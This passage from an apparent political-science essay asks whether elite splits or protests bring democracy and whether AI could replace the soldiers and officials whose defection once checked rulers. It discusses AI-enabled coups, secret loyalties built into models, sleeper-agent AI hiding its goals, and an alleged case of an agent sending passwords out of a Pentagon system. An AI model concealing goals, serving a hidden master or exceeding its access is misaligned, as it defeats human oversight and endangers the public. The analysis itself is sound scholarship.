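| Taiwan | Fight over Lee Teng-hui, 1988–90 | Student sit-in, March 1990 | Division |

Brazil appears twice because a quarrel inside the regime made protest safer in the 1970s, while protest split the government's party in 1984.

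To better judge whether elites or crowds bring democracy, researchers would need exact dates, among other data, because yearly data can't show the order of a split, a protest and a reform that happen in the same year. Dahl and Gleditsch found 70 campaigns that began in the same year as a change in a country's institutions. The change came first in only 14 of them, so a study that counted only the previous year's protests would have missed the other 56. They also found that coup attempts followed recent protest more often than new protest followed a coup attempt, which supports the view that crowds divide regimes.

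Dates are based only on what people could see, and a quarrel may be years older than its first public sign. To find such quarrels, researchers need private evidence, such as the junta transcripts Barros used for Chile or the Politburo papers Hayden read in Poland. These records usually become available only after a regime has fallen, so researchers know least about the regimes that stayed united or survived a split.

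Even exact dates for elite splits and protests would not show that one caused the other, because an economic crisis can divide insiders one month and bring people onto the streets the next. Researchers would need events that affect one group and not the other. Heavy rain on the day of a planned march keeps people at home without changing what generals think of the ruler, so researchers could compare defections after wet and dry march days. A ruler's natural death can start a succession fight that protesters did not cause, as Chiang Ching-kuo's did in Taiwan, and researchers could check whether protest grows afterwards. But one wet day rarely decides whether a regime survives, and a death can also bring out protesters directly, as Hu Yaobang's did in China in 1989.

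## What did popular allies give softliners, and could AI supply it?

Protest seems to bring democracy mainly when some insiders expect to gain by siding with the protesters. Popular allies gave softliners five main things:

- Proof that repression might fail. In South Korea in June 1987, marches wore out the police until the chief in Busan asked for soldiers.
- Soldiers and officials who might disobey. In the Philippines in 1986, crowds stood between rebel officers and President Ferdinand Marcos's tanks, and the crews would not drive through them.
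- Votes and a career after the transition. José Sarney led Brazil's government party until June 1984 and was president within a year, because he had joined the opposition's ticket.
- Labour and taxes that people could withhold. In South Africa, strikes and township revolts discouraged investment until business leaders pressed the government to negotiate.
- Recognition at home and abroad. Poland's communists wanted Solidarity to share the blame for price rises, and the United States offered Poland economic help within two weeks of the round-table agreement.

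Softliners might not need these allies if artificial intelligence (AI) could do the work of soldiers, officials and employees. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could seize power with AI in place of human supporters. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that governments could stop depending on their citizens without anyone planning it. Neither paper discusses softliners, so applying their arguments to regime splits is an inference.

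### When soldiers refuse to fire

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why human security forces restrain a government. Its forces may overthrow it, or let others do so, if it does too much harm to the people it recruits from. Units or individuals can also refuse particular orders. They do not examine how often this happens, but other researchers have.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when soldiers or police defected. This difference probably overstates the effect of defection, because soldiers also desert governments that are already losing.

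The political scientist Eva Bellin argued in 2004 that an army's will to repress depends on whether the state can pay it, whether foreign backers support it, whether officers owe their posts to professional rules or to favour, and how many people they would have to confront. The Arab uprisings of 2011 fit this fairly well. Officers in Tunisia and Egypt could expect to keep their careers under any government, and they did not save their presidents. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy had filled its security forces with Sunnis, many from abroad, and these forces stayed loyal against mostly Shia crowds.

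Contact with protesters matters too. Neil Ketchley (2014) described how protesters in Cairo climbed onto tanks, prayed beside them and chanted that the army and the people were "one hand", which made it harder for soldiers to attack the protesters. In Beijing in May 1989, residents stopped the first troops by surrounding their trucks and arguing with them. The army then brought in units from several regions, which opened fire in June.

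Officers' quarrels with the ruler also affect whether the army defends him. In *Defect or Defend* (2015), Terence Lee compared the Philippines and Indonesia, where parts of the army deserted a dictator, with China and Burma, where the army repressed protests. He argued that personal rulers alienate the officers they pass over, while regimes that share power among their leaders give officers reasons to stay loyal.

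Soldiers often disobey without mutinying, as some South Korean soldiers did when they enforced martial law half-heartedly in December 2024. A ruler deciding whether to repress has to guess beforehand how well his soldiers will obey, which is a large part of why his estimate *r* of the chance that repression will work is so uncertain.

### Replacing soldiers and officials

Forethought notes that even dictators need many people to fight, administer and work for them. Once AI systems can do these jobs better than people, a leader could replace the people with systems that obey only him. He might do this openly, for example by insisting as commander-in-chief that military robots follow his orders. The head of an AI company might instead build a secret loyalty into its systems that passes from one generation to the next. A few people could also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it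 to plan, hack or design weapons.

A leader could seize power without fully automating the army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could stop other units from intervening. Once in power, the leader could replace the people who had helped him.

If this is right, it affects softliners inside the regime as well as their allies outside it. In Przeworski's tipping argument, generals matter because soldiers follow them. If the soldiers are machines that take orders from one office, a general who defects brings no troops with him, and only the people who control that office still matter.

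Automation could also remove one reason regimes divide. Geisel courted Brazil's bishops and editors partly because he feared his own security services, whose interrogators had protectors and ambitions of their own. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, if their owners can control them, would not build up their own power as human officials do. But a ruler would have to fear whoever maintains the systems.

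### What governments use in late 2026

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that its three routes required AI far beyond what existed at the time. AI has improved quickly since, especially at programming and hacking, but governments still use it mostly to help people do their jobs.

AI already helps police find people. Reuters reported in 2023 that facial recognition had helped Russian police detain hundreds of protesters, many of them in the Moscow metro. United Nations investigators reported in 2025 that Iran was using drones and facial recognition to identify women without headscarves. Such tools can help police detain organizers before a crowd forms, but officers still make the arrests.

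In administration, software drafts documents, answers questions and flags suspicious claims, and officials make most of the decisions. Officials can also do harm by following the software. In the Netherlands, a risk-scoring program helped tax officials wrongly accuse thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over this in 2021.

Some Ukrainian drones steer themselves over the last stretch after a pilot has chosen the target. The American company Anthropic supplied its AI model, Claude, for classified US military systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026.

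There is no well-documented case of a government using autonomous weapons against protesters at home or running a ministry without staff. Machines that could control a city by force or govern one are still hypothetical.

### Will the machines obey?

A ruler would want machines that only carry out his orders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He was defending his company's refusal to allow that use, but he also had a commercial reason not to criticize its product.

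An AI system that seems obedient may also serve someone else. Forethought points out that researchers have already built demonstration "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them. In 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to discover. Forethought thinks better AI could make it extremely hard to detect, although detection methods will improve too.

Unreliable machines might not help protesters, since a machine that exceeds its orders could do more harm than the ruler wanted. They would still make a sensible ruler less sure of his forces, though developers may learn to control the machines better.

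Copies of one system are also likely to fail together. Suppose a crackdown needs six of ten units, and each unit has a 90% chance of obeying. If the units decide independently, at least six obey 99.8% of the time. If all ten run the same software and fail for the same reasons, the crackdown succeeds only 90% of the time. The real difference would be smaller, because human units watch what the others do and so don't decide independently either.

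People could still interfere with the machines. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* relays a WIRED report that a contractor's own AI agent ran for about two months in an unclassified Pentagon system and appears to have sent passwords to an outside website. Accenture, the contractor's employer, says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. If the allegations are true, a fairly junior technician can endanger a system that a government depends on. An automated regime would face less risk from captains than Portugal's regime did, but more from its technicians.

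Developers can also build systems to refuse some orders. Forethought recommends that AI follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Such refusals would restore some of the protection that soldiers' consciences give. Forethought acknowledges that this is hard to specify, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what the law is.

The idea is weaker still in a dictatorship, where the ruler writes the law. Brazil's generals suspended habeas corpus by decree, so a machine that obeyed Brazilian law would have gone along with indefinite detention. Obeying the law can even help hardliners. A machine that followed Blas Piñar's reading of Franco's Principles would have refused to carry out Adolfo Suárez's reform.

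### The supplier as a new insider

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) is the best evidence so far on what happens when a supplier sets limits. The US government is elected, but a dictatorship that bought its AI from a private company could face the same problem.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains that the company refused to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted it must be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei accepted that the military makes operational decisions, but said the company's exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

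In March 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which kept military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Two courts then reached opposite results:

- On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled one designation unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had misunderstood how the technology works.
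- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but finding them irrelevant to the risk.

Anthropic asked the appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. That day the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that the company was still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

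The dispute had not ended by late November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government version of Claude after deployment. The appeals court relied instead on the facts that Anthropic trains the model, could in theory send updates, and had supplied a model that sometimes refused tasks, although the company later resolved those refusals. On this evidence, Anthropic's power as a supplier came from its influence over what the next version would do, but nobody showed that it could turn off the version already in use.

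The veto was also costly to use. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. A government with several suppliers can drop the one that objects, and the others will notice. But replacing a supplier takes time. CNBC reported that the Pentagon kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

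A dispute like this can also divide insiders. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration did not fully agree about Anthropic, and its headline contrasts a Pentagon official's position with comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In an authoritarian regime, a softliner might find an ally in such a company.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that authoritarian states are as likely as democracies to lose control to AI systems and the companies that install them. He reasons mostly by analogy with market crashes and pollution, which no government can keep out. His claim seems too general, because a dictatorship can jail the head of a domestic AI company and take over its computers, though a foreign supplier is harder to coerce.

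### Strikes and taxes

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states became more responsive partly because they needed educated workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. They compare a future state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can buy its elites' loyalty without taxing citizens much. Protesters would lose some leverage, since strikes do little damage where machines do the work. Such a regime would also have less reason to build factories and universities like those South Korea's protesters came from.

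The evidence on oil is less clear than this comparison suggests. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil did not make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hold democracy back after the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies. If they are right, AI income would hold democracy back most where the state controls it.

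Rentier regimes can also be vulnerable to a few well-placed workers. The shah of Iran's government relied largely on oil revenue, and in late 1978 a strike by oil workers cut off most of the country's oil exports and helped bring him down. An AI-dependent regime would need electricity, chips and engineers, so some people could still paralyse it, though they would be fewer and easier to watch.

Governments still depend heavily on workers. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century. Of the developments their argument depends on, the replacement of most labour has progressed least, though AI may weaken particular unions much sooner.

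### Votes and recognition

Force could not give many softliners what they wanted. Suárez and Roh Tae-woo, for example, wanted to win elections that their rivals would accept as fair. AI can write propaganda, identify persuadable voters or help falsify a count, but a falsified win does not give a politician the same standing as a real one. For this reason, Geisel wanted the opposition to win a respectable share of the vote in 1974.

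Strong rulers sometimes democratize, as Taiwan's did. The Kuomintang could probably have refused free presidential elections, but it expected to win them. In the earlier example of Slater and Wong's theory, a party concedes when 4*q* is greater than 5*s*, where *q* is its chance of winning free elections and *s* is its chance of keeping power without reform. Even a party certain of winning (*q* = 1) would refuse if *s* were above 0.8. If AI kept *s* above that level, popular parties would no longer have Slater and Wong's reason to concede, although leaders who highly valued an elected mandate might still concede.

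The online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that robot soldiers may follow orders that people would refuse, so governments could ignore mass protest. One reader replied that governments would still need recognition, because holding territory depends on persuading the people there to accept their rule, and robots are no better at this than riflemen. Others answered that a regime that wants only mines and machines does not need to persuade anyone.

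The two sides differ mainly over how much killing a regime would accept. The sceptical reader conceded that robots could secure the mines if their owner were willing to kill or drive out the population. Most rulers in this literature wanted to govern a working country, and many cared about foreign trade, loans or their own reputation. Rulers like these would still need some human cooperation, but it could be much less than in the 1980s. The essay also allows that hackers and saboteurs could disrupt a state that no longer fears crowds.

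A ruler's AI cannot grant him foreign recognition, which depends on other governments. But it can make him less dependent on that recognition by reducing his need for foreign troops or technicians, unless a foreign company supplies the AI.

### If repression almost always works

Przeworski's liberalization game lets us infer what would change if AI made repression nearly certain to succeed, though nobody has observed such a regime. With the values used earlier, a ruler represses when *r* is above 2/3.

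Suppose AI raises *r*, the probability that repression succeeds, to 0.98. Keeping the status quo is worth 4 to the ruler. If he opens the regime and society accepts his terms, he gets a broadened dictatorship, worth 5. If society organizes on its own instead, he represses it and can expect 2.94, because successful repression is worth 3 and failed repression 0. He therefore gains by opening even if he thinks there is almost an even chance that society will misjudge him and organize. He can relax censorship and hold limited elections with little risk of a transition, because he can almost always close the regime again.

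Softliners would have less to offer moderates. They used to weaken the regime's ability to repress by deserting the hardliners. If their departure lowers *r* from 0.8 to 0.5, *r* falls below the threshold and the ruler gives way. If it lowers *r* from 0.98 to 0.95, he still represses. Moderates would also have less to offer softliners, who gain little from having a crowd calmed if they do not fear it. A promise of free elections is also hard to believe from rulers who could cancel them at almost no risk.

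The argument fails if the ruler prefers a transition to a harsher dictatorship. His threshold is then above 1, so he does not repress even if he is certain to succeed. The outcome would depend much more on the personal preferences of whoever controls the systems, and who that is makes a great difference:

| Control of the systems | Chance that repression works | Allies a softliner would still want |
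|---|---|---|
| One faction commands them all | Near 1 for that faction | Voters and foreign governments, if he belongs to it |
| Rival factions each command some | Depends on whether the others intervene | Other commanders, then voters |
| A supplier can switch them off | Depends on the supplier's consent | The supplier and its home government |

If one faction commands everything, a softliner outside it has almost nothing to bargain with. The important struggles would be for control of the command system, and they could end in a palace coup that changes nothing for the public.

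Divided control of AI is more like Chile's junta, where no service could safely act against the others. If a ruler's own systems work 98% of the time but a rival's have a 50% chance of stopping them, *r* falls to 0.49, below the threshold. Rival commanders might then agree on rules and let voters settle their dispute. They might also divide power among themselves or fight, as some evenly matched sides did after communism. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and let no one person command enough of it for a coup.

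If a supplier can cut off the systems, the regime's position resembles that of Poland's communists, who could no longer count on Soviet troops. If there is a 40% chance that the supplier would stop the service during a massacre, *r* falls from 0.98 to about 0.59. A softliner could then do more by persuading the supplier than by organizing a mass protest, although a large protest might itself persuade the supplier. This works only if the supplier can stop the service at once, and nobody has shown that Anthropic can.

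A ruler might also be wrong about *r*. Tired police, worried commanders and hesitant soldiers give him some warning that repression could fail, but an automated force that has never faced a crowd may give none. If he believes *r* is 0.98 when it is 0.5, he opens the regime, represses when society organizes, and faces an insurrection half the time.
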